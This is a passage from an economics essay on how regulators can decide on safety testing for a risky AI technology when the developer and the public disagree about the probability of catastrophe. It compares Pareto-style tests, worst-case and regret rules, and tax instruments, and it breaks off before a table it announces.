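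The entrepreneur's deal passes both tests. But suppose she has no money of her own and must work sixteen hours a day for three years to make the company succeed. If the chance of success is 90%, as she believes, both she and the investor gain, so the deal still passes the no-betting test. If the chance is 30%, as the investor believes, her half of the profit is too little to justify three years of that work. He is glad to invest, but he thinks the deal is bad for her, so it fails the unanimity test.

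### Three deals between the public and the developer

In one possible deal, the public pays the developer $10 billion to accept the testing rule. In another, it pays the developer $0.5 billion to accept the reporting rule. In a third, the public pays the developer $1 billion now, and the developer promises to pay the public $100 billion if the catastrophe happens. We assume this promise doesn't change the developer's behavior, although in practice a large liability might make the developer more careful.

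| Deal | Developer's gain at 0.1% | Developer's gain at 5% | Public's gain at 0.1% | Public's gain at 5% | No-betting test | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule for $10bn | +$0.1bn | +$5bn | −$9.1bn | +$35bn | Passes | Fails |
| Reporting rule for $0.5bn | +$0.08bn | +$4bn | +$0.22bn | +$35.5bn | Passes | Passes |
| $1bn now for $100bn after a catastrophe | +$0.9bn | −$4bn | −$0.9bn | +$4bn | Fails | Fails |

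Both parties would accept all three deals, because the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the public puts it at 5%. In the testing deal, the payment covers the cost of the tests, so the developer gains at any probability above zero. The public gains if the probability is above 1.1%. If both believed it was 2%, for instance, the developer would gain $2 billion and the public $8 billion, so the deal passes the no-betting test. It fails the unanimity test because the developer believes it is taking $10 billion from the public for protection worth $0.9 billion.

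The no-betting test puts no useful limit on the price. By their own beliefs, the developer would accept anything above $9.9 billion and the public would pay anything below $45 billion. Any price in that range passes, because both would gain at the public's 5% estimate of the risk. The developer also loses in a catastrophe, so if it gains from the deal at 0.1%, it gains even more at 5%. The test would therefore allow a frightened public to pay $40 billion for tests that cost $10 billion. No price would pass the unanimity test, because at 0.1% the tests cost $9 billion more than they save, and a payment can only shift that loss from one party to the other.

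The reporting rule passes the unanimity test at any price between $0.42 billion and $0.72 billion. If the developer demanded $30 billion, the public would still agree, but the deal would fail the test. The test therefore protects the public from a developer that exploits the public's fears. This protection seems sensible when the developer created the danger.

The third deal is in effect a bet. The developer gains only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, and the public only if it is above 1%. Together they expect to gain $4.9 billion, yet the deal prevents no damage and creates nothing of value. It does not meet the formal definition of a bet, since a catastrophe would already cost both parties money. But the same argument applies because both are risk neutral and the payments always add up to zero.

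This bet would become insurance if the public needed money so badly after a catastrophe that each dollar was worth as much to it as two dollars today. The public would then expect to gain from the deal if it put the probability of catastrophe above 0.5%, while the developer would still expect to gain if it put the probability below 1%. Both could expect to gain if they agreed that the probability was 0.7%, so the deal would pass the no-betting test. An assessor should therefore find out what each party stands to lose before dismissing such a promise as gambling.

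### What the assessor has to know

An assessor can apply the no-betting test without knowing what anyone believes. If the parties have agreed to a deal, the first condition is met, and the second depends only on what each would gain or lose in each outcome. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an authority that approves large financial deals. The parties would have to show it the possible outcomes, what each side holds and exchanges, and a single belief under which nobody loses, but they would not have to prove that anyone holds that belief. This helps when beliefs are hidden. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, say that Pigouvian taxes (charges equal to the external harm) fall short of the best outcome in their model partly because the regulator cannot observe developers' expectations.

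The unanimity test does require knowing the parties' beliefs about the risk, and this can reverse the developer's incentive to misstate its own. A developer wants the risk to look small if it isn't paid to accept a rule. But if it has been offered $10 billion to accept the tests, it wants the deal to pass, so it has an incentive to claim that the risk is at least 1.2%, which is high enough for the public to gain too.

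Some people would object to either test because they think adults should be as free to act on their beliefs as on their tastes. Gilboa and colleagues disagree, and add that this argument does not extend to institutions that manage other people's money. They would be troubled if a pension fund justified poor returns by saying that it had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs on its members' behalf. The public's side of the testing deal raises a similar concern, because in practice a government would make the payment out of taxes, including those of citizens who think the catastrophe very unlikely.

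### Shared beliefs that nobody holds

A deal can pass the no-betting test because of a belief that every party rejects. Suppose publishing designs might also lead to a discovery worth $100 billion to each group, but both groups consider this impossible. Under a shared belief that gave the discovery a 2% chance and split the rest equally between faster and slower progress, each group would gain 0.02 × 100 + 0.49 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = $1.02 billion. The publication rule would now pass the test, although neither group's opinion of it had changed. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with an example in which the added outcome brings everyone eternal bliss, and they conclude that an assessor must choose the list of possible outcomes with care.

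They still prefer to allow any shared belief. If two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one is wrong, and it is hard to rule out that both are. In their example, one person puts the chances of three outcomes at 40%, 30% and 30%, and another puts them at 30%, 32.5% and 37.5%. A belief of 32.5%, 37.5% and 30% would support their agreement. It differs from each person's belief by at most 7.5 percentage points on any outcome, but no mixture of the two beliefs would produce it. An assessor who considered only mixtures would have to reject this belief entirely, which seems too confident.

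Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a compromise. The shared belief must keep every probability the parties agree on, but can assign any probability to other events. Qu illustrates this with a variation on the pillow bet. A pillow costs $90, and two people agree that there is a 10% chance it contains valuable goose down, in which case they will resell it and make $30 each. One is 80% sure that it contains polyester, and the other is 80% sure that it contains ordinary feathers. If there is no goose down, they will cut it open, and whoever was wrong will pay for the pillow and give the other $10. Each expects to gain 0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = $1.

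This deal passes the no-betting test, because both would gain if they shared a 70% belief in goose down, with 20% for feathers and 10% for polyester. Qu's condition requires the shared belief to keep goose down at 10%. Their combined expected gain is then 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must lose on average, and the deal fails. The publication rule would fail too, because both groups agree that the discovery has no chance.

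Qu respects agreed probabilities because the case for interfering with a deal rests on conflicting beliefs, and the parties' beliefs about these events do not conflict. The parties could still share a mistake. Qu also argues that the stricter tests would block too many deals and so might depress economic activity. One drawback of Qu's own test is that the assessor must know the parties' beliefs. Another is that the parties must agree exactly. If one group gave the discovery a one-in-a-million chance and the other gave it none, the condition would no longer apply to the discovery, and the publication rule would pass again.

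Qu's condition changes nothing for the testing rule, because there are only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the parties disagree about the probability of each. The condition would matter if the assessor described the risk in more detail and found that the parties agreed on part of it. For example, they might agree on the chance of a fault but disagree about whether society could contain it.

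### Hedging when the probability is unknown

The no-betting test can also exclude deals that have nothing to do with betting. It was designed for people who assign an exact probability to each outcome, but many people facing an unfamiliar risk can't do so, a situation economists call ambiguity. In one standard model, maxmin expected utility, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value within that range. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original test may be too narrow for such people.

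Suppose two firms back rival technical standards. The firm whose standard wins will earn $10 billion, and the other will earn nothing. Both firms think the probability that the first will win could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Each judges its position by the worst case, a 30% chance of winning, and so values it at $3 billion. If they agreed to split the winnings equally, each would be certain to get $4.9 billion after total legal costs of $0.2 billion, and both would prefer that.

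No single probability justifies this agreement for both firms. If both were sure of the odds, the first would gain only if its chance of winning was below 49%, and the second only if the first's chance was above 51%. The agreement therefore fails the original test, even though the firms have the same view of the odds and are only protecting themselves. It passes Gilboa and Samuelson's extended test, under which a shared range of probabilities can justify a deal.

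The extended test still rejects ordinary bets. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that it gives the same results as the original test when everyone starts from a position that is the same in every outcome. If a deal's worst expected value within the range is better than a person's safe starting position, the deal is also better at every probability in the range, so any of them can serve as the shared belief.

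The exchange of $1 billion now for $100 billion after a catastrophe also fails the extended test, although neither party starts from a safe position. A catastrophe is the bad outcome for both, so both would judge the deal by the highest probability in the shared range. The developer would need that probability to be below 1%, and the public would need it to be above 1%. The problem with hedging arises mainly when one party does well in the outcome that hurts the other, so it has little bearing on catastrophe rules.

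### Several deals in a row

A regulator who approves deals one at a time can end up approving a bet. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two parties, one certain that outcome A will occur and the other certain that outcome B will. The table shows their gains compared with having no deal.

| Position | First party if A | First party if B | Second party if A | Second party if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
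| After one deal | +2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| After a further deal | +4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |

The opening deal passes the no-betting test because both parties would expect to gain from it if they gave outcome A the same probability, somewhere between 33% and 40%. The further deal also passes, for a shared probability between 60% and 67%. But the two deals together are a bet of 4, and no shared probability would let both parties expect to gain from it.

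This can't happen if each deal only redistributes what the parties already have in each outcome. The opening deal here does more than that, because it destroys one unit in outcome A and creates one in outcome B. Safety rules also change the total, so a regulator considering several compensated rules should assess them together. The unanimity test doesn't have this problem, because if each step benefits everyone under every party's belief, so do all the steps together.

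### When nobody compensates the developer

Most safety rules come without compensation. The no-betting and unanimity tests both require everyone's consent, so neither can approve the testing rule as it stands. They can't approve the uncompensated reporting rule either, although its total value is positive under every belief in dispute. This isn't evidence against either rule. If safety testing were already compulsory, repealing it would also fail both tests, because the public would object. Treating a lack of approval as a rejection would therefore protect whatever law is already in force.

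Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. As Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains, the payments only have to be possible in theory, which is why economists also call this the potential Pareto improvement test. By the parties' own beliefs, the testing rule passes easily, since the public would pay up to $45 billion and the developer needs only $9.9 billion. It also passes the reverse version, usually credited to Hicks, because the developer would pay at most $9.9 billion to escape the tests and the public would want at least $45 billion to give them up.

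Hypothetical payments don't solve the problem of bets, however. The exchange of $1 billion for $100 billion also passes if each party uses its own belief, because both expect to gain even without compensation. One way to deal with the beliefs as well is to look for a payment that would let the rule pass the no-betting test or the unanimity test, even if nobody will actually pay it. The testing rule then passes the no-betting test, and only the reporting rule passes both. For these two rules, the hypothetical unanimity test gives the same results as adding up dollars and requiring a gain under every mixture of beliefs, because a suitable payment exists exactly when there is a net gain at the lowest probability in dispute.

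Economists have argued about hypothetical compensation for decades. Critics object that losers who are never paid remain worse off. Supporters reply that an assessment should measure the total gain, and that its distribution should be settled separately, for instance through taxes. *CBA Generalized* points out that this separation is impossible if a change must actually leave nobody worse off.

There is also a technical objection. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the criterion and then, once it has happened, undoing it can pass too. This is possible because a change can alter prices and people's wealth, and therefore how much each side could pay. According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to challenge cost-benefit analysis as a whole. *CBA Generalized* notes that many authors think the reversals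 invalidate the approach, but that many economists still apply it to important policy questions.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) criticise the usual way of carrying out the test, which is to add up the amounts of money that would leave each person as well off as before the change. They argue that a positive total doesn't guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers. To rule out reversals, all households would need almost identical preferences, which they don't have in real economies. They also consider the ethical judgements behind the test indefensible.

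The technical problems don't arise for the testing rule, because we have assumed that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, however rich they are and whatever happens. The ethical objection remains, but it is weaker than it would be for a new road that destroys somebody's home. The developer would lose money because it could no longer expose other people to a danger without testing for it first, and nobody has offered to compensate those people for the danger either. The developer can reply that this assumes the danger is large enough to justify the tests. By its own estimate of 0.1%, the public gains only $0.9 billion from them, which is too little to cover the developer's loss of $9.9 billion.

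## What should decide when the shared criteria give no verdict?

The testing rule passes under some mixtures of the parties' beliefs and fails under others. Nobody is paying the developer to accept the rule, so it won't consent. But the developer will release its technology either way, so somebody has to decide whether it must test first. That person can use a decision rule that doesn't require a trusted probability, or rely on a procedure that both sides accept as fair.

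### Avoiding the worst case or the worst mistake

Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 5%, and the decision-maker won't say how likely each is. Worst-case choice applies the maxmin expected utility model from the previous section and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Minimax regret means choosing the option that keeps the largest possible mistake small. "Regret" here is a quantity, not an emotion. It is the difference between an option's expected result and that of the best option under the same belief. If *W*(*f*, π) is the expected welfare of option *f* under belief π, the two rules are

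worst-case choice: choose *f* to maximise min over π of *W*(*f*, π);

minimax regret: choose *f* to minimise max over π of [max over *g* of *W*(*g*, π) − *W*(*f*, π)].

The table applies both rules to the original tests and to tests that cost three times as much.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests costing $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $9bn |
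| No tests, when they cost $10bn | $1bn | $50bn | $50bn | $40bn |
| Tests costing $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $29bn |
| No tests, when they cost $30bn | $1bn | $50bn | $50bn | $20bn |

Both rules favour the tests at $10 billion. At $30 billion, worst-case choice still favours them, but minimax regret does not.

Worst-case choice would support any tests that cost less than $50 billion. That is the most the regulator would pay based on its own belief, so the developer's belief has no influence. The cut-off under minimax regret is $25.5 billion, which is also the most that the tests are worth at 2.55%, the simple average of the two beliefs. With two beliefs and a yes-or-no decision, minimax regret always gives the same answer as equal-weight linear pooling, so an assessor cannot use it to avoid averaging.

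The two methods can give different answers when there are more options. Suppose the decision-maker could also choose the reporting rule, which costs $0.5 billion and removes 80% of the risk. Its worst expected loss is $10.5 billion, against $10 billion for the original tests, so worst-case choice still selects the tests. Minimax regret selects the reporting rule, because its largest regret is $0.5 billion, against $9.3 billion for the tests. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, because choosing the tests could waste $9.3 billion to save at most $0.5 billion.

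Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option it ranks last can change its choice between two others. If the tests cost $20 billion, the largest regret is $19 billion with them and $30 billion without them, so minimax regret selects the tests. Suppose the government could also subsidise a faster release, which would bring society $15 billion but double the risk. By the developer's belief, the subsidy would be the best option, and choosing the tests instead would mean a regret of $33 billion. The largest regret from having neither tests nor subsidy is still $30 billion, so minimax regret now selects that option. The subsidy comes last, with a largest regret of $65 billion.

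Under both rules, a party also gains more by overstating the risk than by understating it. A regulator who claimed 10% instead of 5% would raise the cut-off from $50 billion to $100 billion under worst-case choice, and from $25.5 billion to $50.5 billion under minimax regret. A developer who claimed zero instead of 0.1% would lower the minimax regret cut-off by only $0.5 billion and wouldn't change the worst-case cut-off.

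The results also depend on treating the parties' beliefs as the possible truths. If the decision-maker ignored probabilities and considered only whether the catastrophe happens, worst-case choice would support tests costing up to $1,000 billion, and minimax regret up to $500 billion. But this approach would disregard the parties' agreement that the catastrophe is unlikely.

### When the parties give ranges

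The deadlock may arise partly because each party has to state an exact probability. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the European Commission choosing a climate policy when the French government considers any probability of severe warming from 10% to 50% plausible, and the British government any from 40% to 60%. A government clearly prefers one policy to another if it expects a better result from the first at every probability in its range. If the Commission must respect every clear preference that both governments share, it can use only probabilities from 40% to 50%, which both consider plausible.

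Ranges could settle the testing dispute in the same way. Suppose the developer considers any risk from 0.1% to 2% plausible, and the regulator any risk from 1.5% to 10%. The ranges overlap between 1.5% and 2%, where the tests are worth $5 billion to $10 billion, so society can approve them. It makes sense to ask the parties for ranges before turning to worst-case choice or regret. However, both parties may consider the figures in the overlap unlikely, even though neither rules them out.

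If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap. For this case, Danan and colleagues would have the Commission respect shared preferences only when everyone values the possible outcomes alike. The Commission must then use weighted averages of the plausible beliefs, which here are probabilities from 10% to 60%. It may use all of these probabilities, as under the belief-neutral criterion, some of them, or just one.

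The shared criteria can leave a great deal undecided. Suppose a regulator can choose how much safety work to require, and spending *s* billion dollars leaves 1/(1 + *s*) of the original risk. The best amount is zero if the original probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and about $6.1 billion if it is 5%. Every amount in between is best at some probability between those two, so the regulator can't rule any of them out. Choosing for the worst case would select $6.1 billion, and minimax regret would select about $3 billion.

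Danan and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, any consistent way of filling such gaps puts some weight on each option's lowest expected value and the rest on its highest. The weight on the lowest value measures caution, and a weight of 100% gives worst-case choice, which they compare to the precautionary principle. If the weight is the same for every option, the original tests pass when it exceeds 18.4%. The same threshold applied to the weight on the regulator's belief under linear pooling, so in this case adopting more caution has the same effect as trusting the regulator more.

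### A planner who trusts nobody's belief

The true probability might not match anyone's belief. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, starts from experts' conflicting predictions about AI and studies a planner who fears that none of the available beliefs describes the world correctly. The planner imagines an adversary who chooses the probability that makes a policy look worst. The adversary is penalized for moving away from beliefs the planner considers plausible. A number λ sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller λ means a more fearful planner.

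For an untested release, a planner who starts from a single belief *p* would count a loss, in billions of dollars, of

λ ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(1,000/λ)).

If λ is 250 and the planner starts from the developer's 0.1%, the adversary raises the probability to about 5.2%. After subtracting the penalty, the planner counts a loss of about $13 billion and would pay $10 billion for tests. If λ is 300, the loss is $8 billion and the planner would not pay for them. So a planner can start from the developer's figure and still require tests, but the decision depends heavily on λ, and no one can observe how fearful the planner should be.

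When there are several beliefs, Mudekereza's planner can use any set of averages of them, and picks the set that gives the highest welfare under the best policy. Mudekereza proves that this planner always adopts a single person's belief. With λ at 300, the planner would adopt the developer's belief, because the best option costs $8 billion under that belief and $10 billion under the regulator's. It seems perverse to settle a dispute about danger by adopting the belief under which the future looks better. Mudekereza calls the theorem an impossibility result and shows that averaging becomes possible again under further conditions, including that people have different tastes and that there is at least one belief everyone finds plausible.

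### Agreement to withhold judgement

People who hold a range of beliefs may decline to judge an option. Suppose the developer puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 2%, and the regulator puts it between 0.5% and 5%. Both ranges include the break-even probability of 1%, so neither party can say whether the tests are good for society. The averaging condition in Danan and colleagues would still allow society to adopt 5% as its only belief and approve the tests.

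*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proposes that society shouldn't judge one option to be at least as good as another if nobody in it does. In its strongest form, this principle leads to a dictator even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 in one outcome and −70 in the other, while Bob gets the reverse. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for Ann's good outcome. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. The principle would then prevent society from preferring the status quo, even though the reform is certain to leave the two of them 40 worse off in total.

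Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply the principle only where people value the outcomes in the same way. Society must then keep at least one average of each combination of individual beliefs. Averaging 0.1% and 0.5% gives a figure at which the tests fail, and averaging 2% and 5% gives one at which they pass. Society must keep both figures, so it has to withhold judgement, as the parties did. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* gives a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values, such as how much a lost life should count against lost income. Withholding judgement may be the most accurate report an assessor can give, but it doesn't decide whether the developer must test.

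### When the possible loss has no ceiling

A larger potential catastrophe lowers the break-even probability, which can end the deadlock. If the damage were $100,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, the tests would break even at 0.01%, and the rule would pass under both beliefs. In the extreme case of extinction, no one could compensate anyone afterwards, so a promise to pay for the damage would be worthless. People can still say beforehand what they would pay to reduce the risk.

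Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, suggests valuing civilisation roughly as economists value a statistical life, by what people will give up to slightly lower their chance of death. He puts the value of one life very roughly at 100 times a person's consumption, and thinks the figure for civilisation should be much higher. If we use the lower figure and take consumption to be annual, removing a 0.1% chance of everyone's death is worth a tenth of the world's annual consumption, or trillions of dollars. The developer would then agree that $10 billion tests are good for society, even though it thinks extinction is fifty times less likely than the regulator does.

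But as potential losses grow, the assessment may depend on outcomes for which there is almost no evidence. Suppose the developer gives a 0.1% chance to a $1 trillion loss and thinks each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely. The first possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss, the next $2 billion, the next $4 billion, and so on. If the assessor counts losses only up to $100 trillion, the total is $7 billion and the tests fail. Counting losses up to $1,000 trillion raises the total to $15 billion, and they pass. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a twentieth as likely, the total would never exceed $2 billion.

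Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows how such a problem can arise even when the underlying shocks don't have a fat tail. In his model, people have to use finite data to estimate how widely future consumption could vary, and the remaining uncertainty fattens the tail. As shocks grow, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The amount society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption therefore has no limit.

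Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value of a statistical life. A value of 100 gives a minimum of about 1% of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 gives about 0.1%. The answer grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero, and we can't learn from experience where to set the minimum. Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle", but admits that he doesn't know how much more caution it justifies. He also asks how to compare the dangers of climate change with those of proposed remedies, such as geoengineering.

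The main critic, William Nordhaus (2010), shows in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. But people accept tiny risks of death when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the harm they would do should not affect how much we spend.

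His second point matters for the testing rule. An unlimited expected loss justifies tests only if they reduce the probability of the outcomes that make the loss unlimited. Tests that catch ordinary faults but miss the most dangerous ones might leave most of the expected loss in place.

The empirical evidence is mixed. In Nordhaus's data, past collapses in consumption do not have a fat enough tail to trigger the dismal theorem. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions and found no support for the theorem in two of three standard climate models. The third supported it at low discount rates with most estimation methods, and previously published estimates gave it qualified support. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

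The theorem doesn't apply to the testing rule as we described it, because the loss can't exceed $1,000 billion. For a real technology, the parties may disagree about whether such a ceiling exists. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, but says he worries more about the climate. He thinks genetically modified crops are less dangerous, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason to expect limited damage. A developer who wanted to rule out unlimited losses would need a comparable argument.

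### When caution also has a large price

Someone who wants to avoid the worst case must first decide which losses to count. The example so far counts only the money spent on the tests, but they might also delay a technology that would make people richer or cure diseases. Suppose the developer thinks the delay would cost society another $200 billion in lost benefits, while the regulator thinks it would cost nothing. The worst expected loss is now $210 billion with the tests and $50 billion without them, so worst-case choice favours release.

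The economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off between economic growth and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to use it. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If that value starts at 6, how long society should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows.

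In the model, society should use AI for 40 years if utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4.4%. Both cases assume the same yearly risk, so two people could share every belief about AI and still want very different rules because they value wealth differently.

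Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because lives are then at stake on both sides. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, so counting them strengthens the case for caution. In later work estimating how much to spend on making AI safer, Jones argued that at least 1% of GDP a year could be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The two papers are compatible because a technology can be worth developing even if it requires expensive safety work.

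### Who bears the burden of proof

If the evidence can't settle a dispute, the outcome depends on what happens by default, so whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose. A pharmaceutical company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but firms can sell many ordinary products until someone shows that they are dangerous. If the developer had to prove that the risk was below 1%, it would need hundreds of uneventful releases, and until then it would have to test. If the regulator had to prove that the risk was above 1%, it might have to wait for a catastrophe.

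There are good reasons to place at least some of the burden on the developer. It controls the technology and can study it more cheaply than anyone else, and nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other people. The catastrophe would also be irreversible, while the regulator can drop an unnecessary test later. But the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment are irreversible too, and Weitzman himself asks whether a precautionary principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

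The amount of proof the law requires also matters. If exactly one party is right, the $10 billion tests are worthwhile when the regulator is more than 18.4% likely to be right. If the tests cost $30 billion, that threshold rises to 59%. A fixed requirement for "proof of harm" sets the same bar at either cost. A better standard would require stronger evidence for more expensive rules and weaker evidence where a mistaken release would do more damage. The parties may still disagree about whether the regulator has met that standard.

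Weitzman applied the same idea to economic analysis. As Nordhaus quotes him, economists who leave extreme outcomes out of a climate assessment should have to explain why those outcomes don't matter. Nordhaus replies that Weitzman's dismal theorem rests on assumptions too strong to justify shifting the burden so broadly. Even if Weitzman is right that economists must justify what they leave out of a calculation, it doesn't follow that a firm must prove its product safe.

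### Settling the matter by vote or authority

A vote lets people decide without agreeing on the probability. Suppose every citizen would bear an equal share of the tests' cost and of the damage. Each would then vote for the tests if they thought the risk was above 1%, and the median voter's belief would determine the result. A voter who thought the risk was 5% would gain nothing by claiming it was 50%, whereas a similar exaggeration could change the result under worst-case choice or linear pooling.

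Under the testing rule, however, the public pays nothing, so it would vote for the tests whatever they cost the developer. A vote is a better guide when the voters share the cost. Voting also leaves out foreigners and future generations, who may be exposed to the same catastrophe.

The alternative is to let a legislature or an agency with legal authority decide. The developer can accept the decision without changing its belief, just as someone who loses a lawsuit can obey the court and still think it was wrong. But officials can be wrong too, and Mudekereza cites experimental evidence that policy professionals also have biased beliefs. A right of appeal and a duty to give reasons can expose some mistakes, but they can't supply the missing probability.

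An agency needs some way of deciding, so the legislature could choose a method, such as worst-case choice or minimax regret, before any particular dispute arises. A developer that expects to be the optimist in one case might be exposed to another firm's technology in the next, which gives it a reason to consider both sides. That reason is weaker if the same few companies always expect to be the ones facing tests, because they would still know which method suited them and would lobby for it.

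## Which instruments work when the developer's beliefs are hidden?

An agency that has settled the testing dispute still has to get the developer to act on its decision. It can order the tests, or it can leave the choice to the developer and either charge for an untested release or make the developer pay for any damage. Economists often like the last two methods because a firm usually knows its own costs better than an official does. But a developer that is free to choose will use its own belief about the risk, which the agency may not know.

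The developer's own estimate is 0.1%, so it would refuse the tests even if it had to pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. It would agree to them only if it faced a loss of $10,000 billion, ten times the damage. The agency couldn't work out that multiple without knowing the developer's belief.

### A model of a risky release

Guerreiro and colleagues compare these instruments in a two-period model where a single developer sells licences for an AI algorithm to *N* identical households. Each licence harms every household, including those that don't buy one, for example by making fraud easier, so total harm grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer's own exposure to the harm, χ, is zero if it escapes the harm and one if it suffers as much as a household.

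At first, nobody knows how harmful the algorithm is. The developer can sell it to everyone at once or only to a limited group of µ households, which the paper calls beta testing. A limited release produces a public result with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes a result certain. Because α is between zero and one, the first few users add the most to this probability. In the second period, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the algorithm. The developer expects less harm than society does. Neither side changes its starting belief on learning the other's, but both learn from the test.

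Let *v* be what a household will pay for a licence, after allowing for any harm it expects the algorithm to do to its own user. The developer is the only seller, so it charges exactly *v*. Let *h* be the harm that one licence is expected to do to each household. By selling one more licence, the developer gains *v* and suffers χ*h*. Society also gains *v*, but suffers (*N* + χ)*h*. If the developer expects harm of *h*_d and society expects *h*_s, then

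the developer sells to everyone at once if *h*_d ≤ *v*/χ;

the planner would do so only if *h*_s ≤ *v*/(*N* + χ).

Above these thresholds, each would start with a limited release. In the second period, each applies the same threshold to its updated estimate.

Guerreiro and colleagues don't put numbers on the model, so suppose there are 100 households, the developer is fully exposed (χ = 1), and a licence is worth 1. The developer's threshold for expected harm is then 1, and the planner's is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The algorithm is either harmless or does harm of 0.1 per licence to each household and to the developer. The planner thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects harm of 0.05. The developer sees only a 1% chance that the algorithm is harmful, so it expects 0.001 and sells to everyone. The planner would hold back, because it expects each licence to do 101 × 0.05 = 5.05 of harm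 in total, which is 4.05 more than the licence is worth.

The planner would still want to learn whether the algorithm is harmless. Suppose ten users would settle the question for certain, α is one half, and both periods count equally. A test on µ households costs 4.05µ in the first period. If it succeeds, there is an even chance that all 100 households can safely have the algorithm in the second, which is worth 50 on average. The planner chooses µ to make

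50√(µ/10) − 4.05µ

as large as possible, and the answer is just under four households. Such a test has a 62% chance of producing a result. If it produces none, the planner withdraws the algorithm.

A developer would test voluntarily only if it expected its own share of the harm to exceed the price of a licence. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was a restricted release of the AI system Claude Mythos, meant to learn about the risks before a wider release. If their model correctly explains why firms test voluntarily, Anthropic expected to bear much of the harm itself. Unlike the developer in their model, Anthropic may also have cared about the harm to others.

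### Charging for harm after it happens

An ex post Pigouvian tax makes the developer pay for the harm that households actually suffer, as a court does when it awards full damages. If everyone shares the same belief, the developer expects to gain *v* − χ*h* − *Nh* from each licence, the same as society, so it makes the same choices as the planner would about testing, release and withdrawal.

When beliefs differ, the developer uses its own estimate of the tax bill. In the example, it expects a licence to bring in 1 − 101 × 0.001 = 0.90 after tax, so it sells to everyone. The planner expects each licence to cost society 4.05. The tax does correct the second decision, because if the algorithm turns out to be harmful, the developer learns this along with everybody else and the tax makes it withdraw. By then, 100 households have used the algorithm for a period.

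A less optimistic developer might think there is a 20% chance that the algorithm is harmful, and so expect harm of 0.02. Under the tax it would expect to lose 1.02 on each licence, so it would run a test. But it would choose a test of ten households, because it thinks the test is cheaper and more likely to end in a release than the planner does.

### Charging for expected harm in advance

The regulator could instead set the tax beforehand, using its own estimate of the harm. This removes most of the developer's belief from the calculation. What remains is the developer's estimate of its own share of the harm, so the correct tax per licence in the second period is

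*N* *h*_s + χ(*h*_s − *h*_d).

After paying the tax, the developer gains *v* − (*N* + χ)*h*_s, which is what the planner wants. If the test had produced no result, the tax in the example would be 5 for the harm to households plus 0.049 to correct for the developer's optimism.

The first period needs a much larger correction, because an optimistic developer overestimates the value of testing. It is 99% sure that a successful test will lead to a full release, so it values a successful test at 99, while the planner values it at 50. If the regulator ignored this, the developer would again test on ten households. To prevent that, the regulator must add a charge of 49 times the probability that the test succeeds. The total tax on the planner's test of just under four households is about 49 if the developer admits its belief and about 19 if it claims to share the planner's.

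The developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk, as it did when the public offered to pay it for accepting the tests.

Guerreiro and colleagues then look for the best tax that charges every developer the same amount per licence. In the second period, the regulator can set this tax without knowing the developer's belief. It charges nothing if it considers the algorithm safe enough, and takes all the revenue if it doesn't. Hidden beliefs cause difficulty only with the size of the first-period test. The table shows how two developers would respond to two possible charges.

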